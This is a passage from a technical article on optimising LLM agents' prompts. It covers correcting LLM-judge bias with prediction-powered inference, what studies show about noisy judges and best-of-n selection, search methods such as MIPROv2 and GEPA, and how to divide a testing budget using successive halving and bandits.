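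The first term is the share of labelled replies that people passed. The bracket is the judge's pass rate on a large unlabelled set minus its pass rate on the labelled replies, and the weight $w$ sets how much of that difference to add. Suppose people pass 118 of 200 replies (59%), while the judge passes 136 of the same replies (68%) and 70% of several thousand others. By the judge's standard, the labelled replies were slightly worse than usual, so a weight of 0.6 raises the estimate to 59% + 0.6 × 2 points, or 60.2%. The judge's leniency cancels because it raises both pass rates in the bracket.

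PPI++ chooses the weight on the judge's scores that gives the estimate the smallest variance. If the judge is useless, the weight is near zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels. For the company's current instruction, the best weight is about 0.64. It reduces the standard error from 3.5 points to 2.7, so the 200 human labels give about the same precision as 325 would without the judge.

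Prediction-powered inference assumes that the labelled replies are representative of the candidate's own replies. Lee and colleagues simulated a true pass rate of 50% and varied the pass rate in the labelled sample from 25% to 75%. The prediction-powered estimate became biased, while the estimate from the formula with known error rates did not. If the company deliberately labels extra failures to learn how the judge scores them, it can use the error-rate formula directly, but it must reweight the sample before using prediction-powered inference. Both methods assume the human labels are correct.

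Fiedler, who works at the job-search company Indeed, compared the methods on real answers to multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. On biology, Gemma 3 12B was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the judge, the estimates of that lead were:

| Method | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
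| Error-rate formula, shared labels | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Error-rate formula, labels for each model | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, labels for each model | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge's $d$ was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's, so using the same error rates for both models was badly wrong. PPI++ picked the right winner but overstated the winner's lead, and its interval missed the true value. With representative labels, the interval should miss only about once in 20 times, so an unlucky split of the questions is one possible explanation.

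Fiedler recommends checking $d$ for each model and the difference between the two values before trusting a shared correction. A shared correction can pass this check and still be wrong. On mathematics, the two models were practically tied and the interval for the difference in $d$ included zero, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded a tie.

### How many labels a comparison takes

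Guarding against candidate-dependent bias takes many human labels when the gain is small. Without a judge, people would have to label both replies on about 970 tasks to confirm the rewrite's four-point gain. Prediction-powered inference doesn't assume that the judge is equally accurate on both versions. With unlimited judged replies, it would reduce the number of tasks to about 770 if the judge errs independently on every reply, or about 440 if the judge treats equally good replies to the same complaint alike.

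*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) cites a 2025 proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that when a judge is no more accurate than the systems it assesses, correcting its scores can't reduce the number of labels needed by more than half.

A smaller sample can rule out only serious problems. If people label 200 replies from each version, the company can compare how much the judge's pass rate exceeds the human pass rate for each version. The standard error of that comparison is about four points, as large as the false gain of the candidate that cites policy. An optimiser that tries 40 candidates would also need 40 labelled samples. In practice, a team can label enough replies to properly correct the judge's scores for only one or two finalists, so it must rely on raw judge scores during the search.

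### The case for noisy judges

Mishler argues in *Even (very) noisy LLM evaluators are useful for improving AI agents* that a judge's raw scores are usually good enough for choosing between candidates. TensorZero, which published the article in June 2026, makes software for building and improving LLM agents, so it has an interest in the conclusion.

Scoring each agent on many tasks averages out the random part of the judge's error. The remaining bias reverses a ranking only if it favours the worse agent by more than the true gap between the two agents.

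Mishler tested this on five tasks. Each task had 25 agent variants, which differed in their prompts and models, and 50 recorded runs per variant. Programs computed the true scores. The table shows how well the judge's scores tracked the true scores, first across single outputs of one variant and then across the variants' averages. The last column gives the share of the 300 pairs of variants that the judge ranked correctly.

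| Task | Correlation, single outputs | Correlation, averages | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld (a navigation game) | 0.81 | 0.97 | 97% |
| Wordle (a word game) | 0.41 | 0.96 | 87% |
| Extracting names from text | 0.08 | 0.75 | 82% |
| Extracting data from NDAs | 0.28 | 0.43 | 64% |
| Business management | 0.22 | 0.50 | 64% |

On Wordle, the judge was good at telling which agent played better, though its scores for single games were poor. On the last two tasks, it ranked more than a third of the pairs wrongly, and the results don't show whether more runs would have helped.

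The test was also easier than an optimiser's usual problem. Variants built on different models are likely to differ more in score than an incumbent and a light edit of it. The model that wrote the judges had a training set and instructions to match the true scores as closely as possible. The judge's averages and the true averages also came from the same 50 runs, so a variant's luck in those runs would affect both.

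Han and Kim give stronger evidence on both sides. They took 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena in which a user had chosen between answers from two of nine models, and had five judges compare each pair of answers in both orders. They fixed their hypotheses and analysis in advance, but dropped a sixth judge after seeing some of the results.

All five judges agreed poorly with single votes. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was best, with a kappa of 0.30, followed by Claude Haiku 4.5 at 0.27. Yet when Han and Kim ranked the nine models by each judge's verdicts, these two judges placed only 2 of the 36 pairs in a different order from the users, which supports Mishler's argument. GPT-6 Luna, with a kappa of 0.05, reversed 15 of the 36, which is close to random. It ran with reasoning switched off, which may have contributed.

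They also tested whether more verdicts would help. In 23 pairs of models, users had preferred one model at least 60% of the time. For 22 of these pairs, 25 verdicts from Haiku or Flash-Lite were enough to reproduce the users' choice reliably. Claude Opus 5.5 could not reliably reproduce it on 8 pairs, nor Luna on 16, at any sample size tested, up to 100 verdicts. Some of these pairs were probably near-ties for the judge that a larger sample would settle. In the others, the judge favoured the model users liked less, so more verdicts would only have confirmed that preference.

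A judge can disagree with users without being wrong. Han and Kim suggest that larger models such as Opus may give more weight to correctness and less to presentation than casual voters do. A team that wants to please such voters would still have done better with the cheaper judges, but it could not have known this from the models' price or general ability.

Adding a second judge helped only partly. When Han and Kim accepted a conclusion only if Luna and Haiku both reached it, only 8 of the 23 pairs got a conclusion, though 7 of those 8 matched the users' own. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on all 23 pairs, including the one they both got wrong.

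### Choosing one output for one input

Some agents use best-of-n selection, writing several answers to the same request and letting a judge pick one. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) tested this on 5,000 Chatbot Arena requests, each with four answers from Llama models. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100, and stored reference scores served as the truth.

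The study measures recovery, the share of the quality gap between a random pick and the best pick that the judge closes. If a random pick has an average quality of 0.75, the best pick 0.90 and the judge's pick 0.78, recovery is 0.03 / 0.15, or 20%. GPT-5's recovery was 21.0%, and it chose the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for a random choice.

Among answers to the same request, the judge's scores had a correlation of only 0.27 with the reference scores. A conventional check would have missed this because it pools all the answers, and the pooled correlation was 0.47, which many teams would accept. The pooled figure was higher because most of the variation in both sets of scores was between requests. The judge's scores reflected which requests tended to get poor answers, but that doesn't help to choose among four answers to the same request.

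Ties were another obstacle, because the judge used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers to a request the same score in 67% of pairs. Landesberg then had GPT-5 compare answers directly on 7,000 pairs, which cut ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. Where the separate scores had tied but one answer was better according to the reference, GPT-5 nearly always chose one in the direct comparison and was right 78.5% of the time. The judge could therefore often tell apart answers that it had scored the same.

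The 61% is somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad answer that was easy to reject. Pairwise judging also lost its advantage in a stricter test, in which the judge compared all four answers with one another and Landesberg counted the tokens used. It did worse than separate scores for GPT-4.1-mini and, in a pilot, for GPT-5. Recovery depends heavily on the judge. With separate scores on a smaller set of 500 requests, it ranged from 18.6% for Llama 3.3 70B to 69.4% for GPT-5.2.

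Kim (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, tested a model as judge in a feedback loop. A Gemini model converted a picture of a table into HTML. The same model then scored the result from 0 to 100, listed its errors, and used that feedback to convert the picture again. The loop produced eight versions of each table, for 476 tables from financial reports and 272 from a mixed collection of documents. A program that the loop could not access scored each version's similarity to a reference from 0 to 1.

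The judge gave equal scores to 49.1% of pairs of differing versions in the financial set and 37.5% in the mixed set. Many of these ties hid real differences. Among pairs that differed by at least 0.05 in similarity, 42.2% still tied in the financial set and 23.6% in the mixed set.

| Choice of version | Financial tables | Mixed documents |
|---|---|---|
| First version | 0 | 0 |
| Highest judge score, ties to the earliest | −0.006 | +0.007 |
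| Last version | −0.020 | +0.002 |
| Best version, chosen with the reference | +0.019 | +0.026 |

The numbers are average changes in similarity from the first version. Both sets contained versions better than the first, but no way of using the judge's scores improved on the first version in both. Kim also tried replacing the kept version only when a later one scored higher by a fixed margin. A margin of 20 points gained 0.012 on the mixed documents, though Kim picked that margin after seeing the results. On the financial tables, no margin helped, and with the largest margins, no revision replaced the first version.

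Pairwise judging did no better than random choice here. Judges from other companies produced fewer ties, but their rankings were either almost unrelated to the reference or negatively related to it. One likely reason is that the first versions were already good, which left little room for improvement. In a smaller test on 100 tables, a weaker model left more room, and the judge's choices beat random ones.

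### Why both findings can hold

Most of the apparent conflict comes from confusing two uses of a judge: choosing the best of several replies to one task (best-of-n selection), and choosing an instruction by its average score over many tasks. Suppose a judge's score for each reply has random error with a standard deviation of 20 points on a 100-point scale, and one instruction produces replies that are 5 points better on every task. Given one reply from each instruction, the judge scores the better one higher 57% of the time. With scores averaged over 20 tasks, it ranks the instructions correctly 79% of the time, and over 400 tasks, more than 99.9%. The same judge could therefore be nearly useless for best-of-n selection but reliable for choosing an instruction. An optimiser that tests each candidate on 20 tasks gets only part of the benefit of averaging.

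A comparison needs more tasks when the judge is weak. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's score differences and the true differences on single tasks, and the judge treats both versions alike, the number of tasks needed grows by a factor of about $1/\rho^2$. Landesberg found a correlation of 0.27 within requests, which would multiply the number by about 14.

Averaging doesn't remove an error that the judge repeats from task to task. In Kim's study, the judge marked a section label in an ordinary table cell as a mistake, although the reference required that layout, and the next version turned the label into a merged heading across the table. A judge that did this consistently would give higher scores to any instruction that produced more merged headings, on every table with such labels. The reference's convention is partly arbitrary, and no human reviewers checked which layout was more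 useful. Stating the required layout in the judge's rubric might remove this particular error.

Mishler accepts that such biases can reverse a ranking, so the remaining disagreement is about how often they do. The biases can be large when a judge compares different models. Han and Kim found that Opus 5.5 scored Anthropic's models 10 points higher than users did, and Alibaba's 19 points lower. Most of this bias should affect two instructions for the same model equally, but the true difference between the instructions is usually small too. None of these experiments isolates small edits to one agent's instruction, so they can't show how often a judge would rank them wrongly.

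## How are better candidates found without gradients?

A judge can only compare existing candidates, so an optimiser also needs a way to produce new ones. Random changes to the text are a poor choice because each candidate costs money to test.

### Why small numerical steps fail on text

If a candidate is a number, engineers can estimate a slope by experiment. They measure the score at θ and again at a slightly larger value, θ + h, and calculate

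$$\frac{\hat\mu(\theta + h) - \hat\mu(\theta)}{h}.$$

Suppose the invented company is adjusting how long its agent waits for the order database. If the pass rate is one point higher at 12 seconds than at 10, the slope is half a point per second, and 14 seconds is a sensible next try. CMA-ES, a standard method for adjusting several numbers at once, samples values from a normal distribution. It adapts the distribution's centre, size and shape to the scores (Redko, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026, *Prior Knowledge or Search?*).

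An instruction is made of discrete words, so it has no equivalent of the step size h, and the effect of changing one word is a poor guide to the effect of changing another. Melcer and colleagues point out that methods based on textual gradients leave the size of a step undefined. There are also too many possible steps to test, since with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 200-token instruction has about 20 million versions that differ from it in a single token. Measuring even one small edit can take thousands of tasks. If a one-word change gains one point and alters the result on 5% of tasks, the company needs about 3,900 paired tasks for an 80% chance of detecting the gain.

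### Letting a model write the edit

A language model can read a failure and make a larger, coherent edit to address it. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a typical loop. The software runs the current prompt on training examples, collects the wrong answers, and sends them with the prompt to a second model, which writes several revisions. It then scores the revisions on separate validation examples, keeps the best and starts again. The study stopped after three rounds and tested the final prompt on examples not used in the search.

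The short history in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) shows that early methods differed mainly in the information they gave the model that writes the prompts. APE (2022) asked a model for candidate instructions and scored them. OPRO (2023) also gave the model earlier prompts with their scores so it could look for a pattern. ProTeGi (2023) added written critiques of failures, called "gradients", and carried several of the best prompts forward from each round.

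Redko and colleagues describe how using a language model to propose candidates differs from using a numerical optimiser such as CMA-ES. A numerical optimiser starts with no knowledge of the task but fits its own parameters to the results as they arrive. A language model's broad general knowledge can make its early guesses good, but its weights stay fixed during the search, so earlier trials can influence it only through the text of the prompt.

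### MIPROv2

MIPROv2 prepares all its candidate instructions and demonstrations before it starts searching for a good combination. Demonstrations are worked examples that go into the prompt. The method suits agents with several modules, which are steps that each have their own instruction. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes MIPROv2's most thorough setting, in which a model proposes 18 instructions for each module and the software builds 18 sets of demonstrations from the agent's successful runs. One module has 18 × 18 = 324 combinations and two modules have about 105,000, so the software can test only some of them.

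A statistical model called a tree-structured Parzen estimator picks which combinations to test. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) explains that it models promising and less promising combinations separately. Suppose the software has tested 50 combinations and counts the top ten as promising. Instruction 7 appears in four of those ten (40%) and in two of the other 40 (5%), a ratio of 8. Instruction 3 appears in one of the ten (10%) and eight of the 40 (20%), a ratio of 0.5. The next combination is therefore more likely to include instruction 7 than instruction 3. The software scores that combination, updates the frequencies and repeats. At the end, it validates the most promising combinations and returns the best.

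This pooling helps when scores are noisy, because every combination that contains an instruction provides evidence about it. But MIPROv2 chooses from a fixed set of instructions, so it cannot write a new one if the tests show that all 18 mishandle damaged goods.

### GEPA

GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto), which Agrawal and colleagues released in July 2025, writes new instructions throughout the search. It uses training tasks to find failures and a separate selection set to decide which candidates to keep. After running the starting agent on the whole selection set, it repeats five steps until the budget runs out:

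1. Choose a candidate from the pool, and one of its modules to edit. The modules take turns.
2. Run the candidate on a minibatch of three training tasks and record the traces, the scores and any written feedback.
3. Show these records and the module's current instruction to a reflection model, which writes a new instruction. The request asks it to include facts about the task that the agent may lack, and any strategy that would work on other tasks.
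4. Run the edited agent on the same three tasks, and discard the edit unless the average score rises.
5. Run each surviving candidate on the full selection set, store its score on every task and add it to the pool.

The three-task check needs few agent runs but is noisy. The company's rewrite is truly four points better than the current instruction, yet it would outscore it on three random tasks only 27% of the time. At the end, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average on the selection set. That average is likely to be too high, as is MIPROv2's, because the same scores were used to choose the candidate.

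Suppose the company's instruction is "Check the order and the refund policy, then write a polite reply." In the minibatch, the agent passes one complaint and fails two. One failure concerns a vase that arrived broken. The trace shows that the agent found the 30-day limit, saw that the order was 40 days old and refused a refund. The feedback is "Wrong decision: the limit does not apply to goods damaged in transit." The reflection model adds "Before you refuse a refund because of its date, search the policy for exceptions" to the instruction. The edited agent passes two of the three, so GEPA runs it on the selection set.

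Suppose that set has only four tasks, and the pool already contains another edit, which tells the agent to ask for a missing order number:

| Candidate | Late parcel | Broken lamp | No order number | Wrong colour | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | pass | fail | fail | pass | 50% |
| Search for exceptions | pass | pass | fail | pass | 75% |
| Ask for order number | pass | fail | pass | fail | 50% |

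GEPA keeps every candidate that has the best score on at least one task, then removes any candidate if another does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. It removes the original because "search for exceptions" does at least as well on all four tasks. It keeps "ask for order number" because only that candidate handles the missing number. GEPA then picks a candidate to edit at random, in proportion to the number of tasks on which each is best or tied for best. This number is three for "search for exceptions" and two for "ask for order number", so GEPA edits the first 60% of the time and the second 40% of the time, whereas an optimiser that always edits the highest scorer would now edit only "search for exceptions".

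The surviving candidates form the Pareto front, which keeps candidates with useful ideas even if their average scores are low. When scores are noisy, a candidate that passes one hard task by chance can also stay on the front and use up part of the budget.

### GEPA's published results

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with MIPROv2 and with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that changes the model's weights. GRPO runs the model several times on the same task and makes the choices in the better runs more likely. Since it needs the weights, the comparison used an open model, Qwen3 8B. GRPO had 24,000 runs per task. GEPA had between 1,839 and 7,051, close to what MIPROv2 used. The scores on test questions were:

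| Benchmark | Task | Start | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Answer questions from several documents | 42.3 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 |
| IFBench | Obey precise output constraints | 36.9 | 35.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 |
| HoVer | Find the documents that bear on a claim | 35.3 | 38.7 | 47.3 | 52.3 |
| PUPA | Get outside help without revealing personal data | 80.8 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 91.9 |
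| AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 27.3 | 38.0 | 20.0 | 32.0 |
| LiveBench-Math | Mixed mathematics | 48.7 | 51.3 | 46.6 | 52.0 |
| Average | | 45.2 | 48.9 | 47.8 | 54.9 |

GEPA's average lead over GRPO is about six points, but most of it comes from HotpotQA and HoVer. On the other four benchmarks, the lead averages 0.7 points. GRPO scored higher on AIME, but that test has only 30 questions, and each system attempted them five times. Most of the GRPO runs trained only a small set of added weights, but Agrawal and colleagues found a similar gap when they trained all the weights on a two-step version of HoVer.

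MIPROv2 raised the average for GPT-4.1 Mini, a black-box model, from 53.0 to 58.7, and GEPA raised it to 65.2. An optional merge step, which combines modules from different candidates, raised GEPA's average to 66.4. On Qwen3 8B, the same step lowered GEPA's average to 52.4.

Keeping the Pareto front of candidates seems to improve results. On four of the benchmarks with Qwen3 8B, GEPA gained 12.4 points over the starting prompts. A version that always edited the top-scoring candidate gained 6.1 points, and one that kept the best four candidates gained 5.1.

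Rules can score five of the six benchmarks by comparing an answer with a reference, checking whether the agent retrieved the right documents, or testing whether an output meets a stated constraint. The sixth, PUPA, bases part of its score on the quality of a free-form reply, which a model probably judges. GEPA's main results are therefore evidence about search with mostly reliable scores, and a team whose only score comes from a judge may see smaller gains.

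### What written feedback adds

A reflection model given only a score of 0 can infer that the run failed, but not why. In Agrawal and colleagues' tests, the feedback for HotpotQA and HoVer also listed the relevant documents the agent had not yet found, and the feedback for IFBench listed which constraints it had met and which it had broken. If three missing documents are all about the region around the town in the question, for example, the reflection model can write a rule about searching for the wider region.

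GRPO learned from the scores alone, and GEPA's lead over it was largest on the two benchmarks whose feedback named missing documents. This is consistent with written feedback helping, but the two methods also differ in almost every other way. Two other prompt optimisers, TextGrad and Trace, had the same budget and nearly the same feedback as GEPA on GPT-4.1 Mini but averaged only 59.1 and 56.3, so the way an optimiser uses feedback evidently matters too. *AdaGEPA* (2026) changed how GEPA chooses which feedback to show the reflection model. On a dialogue task, its prompts after half the budget beat standard GEPA's full-budget prompts by 7.7 points on new dialogues about familiar services and by 5.2 points on dialogues about unfamiliar services.

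Some of the gain from revising a prompt doesn't depend on feedback. Melcer and colleagues asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to improve a prompt without showing it any examples or results. Accuracy rose significantly on graduate-level science questions and on arithmetic with invented operators, but not on logic puzzles about who is lying. Revisions based on feedback did better than those made without it on the arithmetic and the puzzles.

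### When the critique is wrong or varies

In tests by Melcer and colleagues, wrong reference answers caused no significant loss, but leaving the answers out lowered accuracy on the logic puzzles, possibly because even a wrong answer gives the reflection model an example of the form an answer should take.

They also replaced the reference answers with a critic model, which graded each answer from 0 to 100 without seeing the correct one. On the puzzles, the critic's feedback did worse than feedback from reference answers when the software accepted every revision. Accuracy rose significantly when the software wrote three revisions at a time and accepted the best only if it improved the score on 50 validation questions.

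Validation can catch a bad critique only if the validation scores are right. In an exploratory test, Melcer and colleagues put wrong answers in the validation set as well, and accuracy fell on one of the three datasets. Using one judge for both the critique and the score carries a similar risk. If the judge wrongly marks replies as too short, it will probably also give a higher score to a candidate that makes them longer.

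Critiques vary too, because the model that writes them samples its words. The same three failures can lead to a different edit each time. This gives the optimiser more to choose from within one search, but two searches with identical settings can end with different prompts. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) reports that GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark from 85.2% to 90.8%. The gain held on test questions, but it came from one optimisation run, and the paper notes that another run might not do as well. The winning prompt included an instruction to output only the final boxed answer, a format change like those Melcer and colleagues described, and the average response time fell by 30%.

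### Optimisers that edit code

The same loop can edit an agent's code. The company could replace its new sentence about exceptions with code that searches the policy whenever the agent is about to refuse a refund and adds the result to the prompt. The search would then run every time, whereas the model may not follow the sentence in some runs. But a faulty code edit can crash the agent on every task. Access to code also gives an optimiser more shortcuts, so it matters more to limit what it can change.

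AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, and its open-source counterpart OpenEvolve apply evolutionary search directly to code (Agrawal et al.). They keep a collection of programs, have a model modify the promising ones, and score the results. This works best when a program can express the whole solution and a script can test it. Control code for a customer-service agent is harder to score, because its effect appears only after the agent has handled many complaints.

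Redko and colleagues show that repeated feedback does not always improve code. They asked models to write kernels, the small programs that graphics processors run, and to revise them over up to five rounds using compiler errors and timing results. The share of kernels that compiled and gave correct results generally rose from round to round in CUDA, a widely used language, but fell in TVM IR, which is much rarer in public code. With unusual input sizes, a conventional tuning program beat the language model on roughly 70% of the kernels. Most agents run on common languages such as Python, so a team is more likely to see improvement across rounds, as in CUDA, unless its harness uses a private or obscure format.

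### Steering the runs and leaving the prompt alone

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, ICML 2026) keeps the prompt fixed and instead intervenes while the agent works. For each new task, the software starts 15 attempts in parallel. At chosen steps, a small value model reads each unfinished attempt and predicts how much reward it will still earn. The software then draws a new set of 15 from these attempts, with better odds for the promising ones, so weak attempts tend to disappear and strong ones continue as several copies. The copies then diverge because the agent's model samples its output.

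The method imitates a kind of reinforcement learning that rewards success but penalises departures from the original model. The ideal result of such training is already known:

$$\pi_*(s) \propto \pi(s)\, e^{r(s)/\beta}.$$

Here $s$ is a whole attempt, $\pi(s)$ its probability under the unmodified agent, $r(s)$ its total reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Users can't train a black-box model to follow $\pi_*$, but they can sample attempts from $\pi$ and reweight them by the exponential factor. Suppose three unfinished attempts have predicted rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. With $\beta = 1$, their chances of being picked in each draw are 24%, 32% and 44%. With $\beta = 0.1$, they are 0.2%, 5% and 95%.

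To build the value model, Hwang and colleagues first ran the agent on training tasks and recorded the rewards. They then trained an open model with 8 or 11 billion parameters to predict the remaining reward from a partial attempt. They compared the method with best-of-15, which lets all 15 attempts finish undisturbed, in a simulated shop, a set of science experiments and a crafting game:

| Agent's model | Environment | One attempt | Best of 15 | Agentic Monte Carlo |
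|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | WebShop | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | SciWorld | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | TextCraft | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5.1 | WebShop | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.1 | SciWorld | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.1 | TextCraft | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.79 |

Most of the improvement over a single attempt comes from making 15 attempts, and steering adds a smaller amount. With GPT-5.1 on WebShop, the gain from steering is only about 1.5 standard errors. On TextCraft, steering made GPT-5.1 worse. Hwang and colleagues suggest that its attempts there were short and similar, so the value model had little variety to learn from and removed some good attempts. In a separate comparison on SciWorld with a small Qwen model, the method scored higher than GRPO training once it used 25 attempts per task, though the GRPO scores came from another paper.

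Both multi-attempt methods return the attempt with the highest reward from the environment. A simulated shop supplies that reward immediately, but a real customer doesn't. The company could use a judge instead, but Landesberg's results suggest that the judge would often miss the best attempt. The company would also have to copy the order database along with each unfinished attempt, and it could not rewind an attempt after the agent had written to the customer. This approach also needs about 15 runs for every complaint, whereas the search for a better prompt is done only once.

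### Comparisons with simpler search

Reflection and Pareto selection are worth their complexity only if they beat a plain search with a similar budget. *Simplicity Goes Far* (Chen, 2026) tests this with a simple method. The method shows a model a few random training examples, asks it for an instruction, scores that instruction on 15 to 50 validation tasks, and keeps it if it beats the best so far. The method never shows the model a failure, a score or an earlier instruction.

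On GPT-4.1-mini and the same six benchmarks, the simple method matched GEPA's average of about 61%. It used 1,761 runs per benchmark, compared with GEPA's 3,936, and cost $7.70 rather than $11.34. GEPA did better on HotpotQA, by six points, and on LiveBench-Math, while the simple method did better on IFBench, PUPA and HoVer.

The comparison is tentative because each figure comes from a single seed and the budgets differ. On HoVer, the simple method did poorly with a small budget, so Chen reported a result with 7,068 runs, about as many as GEPA had. On HotpotQA, the simple method tried only 20 instructions. Chen used GEPA's published budget, but GEPA might have reached 61% with fewer runs. Even so, much of what a team gains from GEPA may come from writing several reasonable instructions and measuring them.

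Chen ran a similar test on StablePrompt, which uses reinforcement learning to train the model that writes the prompts. Removing the training made no significant difference on text classification and cut the cost of a run by about two thirds. With the same number of training rounds, the trained version still scored 1.8 points higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 2.3 points higher on a set of open-ended generation tasks.

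Prompt search may help the strongest models less. *Compile as Hypothesis* (2026) found no statistically significant gain from structured prompt search on frontier reasoning models, and six ways of optimising tied on 190 difficult exam questions. It argues that a prompt can correct how a model approaches a task but can't supply knowledge the model lacks. But a tie on 190 questions is weak evidence of no effect. If two prompts give different results on 20% of the questions, a gain must be at least nine percentage points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. An agent's prompt can also supply facts the model couldn't work out by reasoning, such as the company's refund exceptions.

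The best choice among the elaborate methods depends on the setting. Kleinkop and colleagues concluded this after using GEPA and four other optimisers to tune the prompts of judges that rate shopping chatbots.

### Which models make good optimisers

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, ran the same search with 15 models on eight tasks, two each in route planning, prompt writing, finding equations and designing packing rules. In each round, the model saw some of the best candidates so far and wrote ten new ones. Each search lasted 30 rounds, and they ran each one twice, for a total of 72,000 candidates.

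Models that were better at solving a task directly also tended to finish with better candidates, but models with nearly equal direct ability often finished with very different scores. The rate at which a search improved on its best result explained about twice as much of the variation in final scores as direct ability did. The novelty of a model's proposals explained almost none of that variation. Successful searches mostly made frequent small improvements, and their candidates became more alike over time.

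Part of this finding is nearly true by definition, because a search that improves more often will usually finish higher. Zhang and colleagues got better evidence by replacing some of a good optimiser's proposals with those of a model that was about as good at solving the tasks directly but improved on its starting material less often. Results fell steadily on route planning and packing, and less consistently on prompt writing. The models were from the GPT-4o generation, and word-overlap formulas scored the prompt tasks. With a noisy judge, some small improvements would be due to luck, so a high rate of apparent progress would be less trustworthy.

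A search can also get stuck by making small improvements around the current best. Redko and colleagues gave three models 50 trials each to minimise unknown mathematical functions. On functions with many low points, the models beat CMA-ES on 82 of 100 problems on average. On problems based on physical systems, where good solutions were isolated, they beat it on only 40 of 100. When the researchers supplied ten random trials and asked for the next ones, the models' first proposal was always closest to the best trial so far, even when they were asked to act as a more exploratory optimiser.

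GEPA's Pareto front is one way to counter this tendency. The reflection model still makes a local edit, but the software sometimes has it edit a candidate other than the current leader. The steady refinement that Zhang and colleagues found useful can then continue from several starting points.

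## How should a limited number of runs be divided among candidates?

GEPA first tests each new edit with three runs, and uses a full selection set only if the edit passes that check. Other methods divide their runs differently. The invented company's 640 runs, which cost $320, could test 64 candidates ten times each or 4 candidates 160 times each. Testing 64 candidates makes it more likely that one of them is an excellent instruction, but with only ten noisy scores per candidate, the company is less likely to identify it.

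### More candidates or better measurements

A simple model shows how the two considerations balance. Suppose the candidates' true pass rates follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation τ of 4 points, and the company runs all of them on the same tasks. The paired variance in the invented example was about 0.198. Each of the two versions contributes half of that, so the noise per run is $\sigma^2 = 0.099$. If $k$ candidates get $n$ runs each and the company keeps the top scorer, its true pass rate beats the average candidate's by an expected

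$$\frac{\tau^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n}}\; M_k,$$

where $M_k$ is the expected maximum of $k$ draws from a standard normal distribution, such as 1.77 for 16 draws.

| Candidates | Runs each | Expected true advantage of the top scorer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 160 | 3.5 points |
| 8 | 80 | 4.3 points |
| 16 | 40 | 4.4 points |
| 32 | 20 | 4.1 points |
| 64 | 10 | 3.5 points |

Any number of candidates from 8 to 32 works about equally well here. Testing fewer is better when the true pass rates are closer together. If their standard deviation were 2 points, 8 candidates would be best and the advantage would be only 1.4 points.

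The differences between real candidates can be smaller than the noise in a single measurement. Zhu and colleagues tested 19 new prompts for a chatbot on live users and estimated that the prompts' true effects had a standard deviation of 1.9%, while the typical standard error of a single measurement was 3.1%.

### Successive halving

Equal division spends as much on a hopeless candidate as on a promising one. Successive halving tests every candidate briefly, drops the worse half, and divides the next round's runs among the rest. With 16 candidates and four rounds of 160 runs:

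| Round | Candidates | New runs each | Total runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 8 | 20 | 30 |
| 3 | 4 | 40 | 70 |
| 4 | 2 | 80 | 150 |

Equal division would give every candidate 40 runs. The last two candidates instead have 150 each, which reduces the standard error of the difference between them from 7.0 points to 3.6.

The drawback is a very noisy first round. Suppose the company's rewrite has a true pass rate of 64% and competes with 15 candidates whose true pass rate is 60%. It passes five or fewer of its first ten tasks 27% of the time. If all 16 candidates run on the same ten tasks, the rewrite is eliminated in the first round about 35% of the time, compared with 50% if half the candidates were eliminated at random. Even a candidate 10 percentage points better than the rest would be eliminated about one time in six. Later rounds are more precise, but they don't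 retest eliminated candidates.

Successive halving therefore works well when many candidates are clearly bad, for example because their edits crash the agent, but poorly when the candidates are 16 light rewordings of one instruction. The early results also helped select the finalists, which biases those results upward, so the last 80 runs are a better guide to the finalists' real level than all 150.

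### Bandits and upper confidence bounds

Statisticians study this kind of allocation as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines with unknown payouts. In the classic version, the gambler tries to win as much as possible while learning the payouts. In best-arm identification, only the final choice counts. Offline testing fits best-arm identification because no customer sees the failed runs, while testing candidates on live customers is closer to the classic version.

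Many bandit methods keep every candidate available and decide after each result which one to run next. An upper confidence bound (UCB) is a candidate's average score plus a bonus for uncertainty. Ren and colleagues write it as

$$\mathrm{UCB}(\theta) = \hat\mu(\theta) + \beta\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{T(\theta)}},$$

where $T(\theta)$ is the number of runs the candidate has had, $n$ the total budget and β a number that sets the size of the bonus. The method always runs the candidate with the highest bound.

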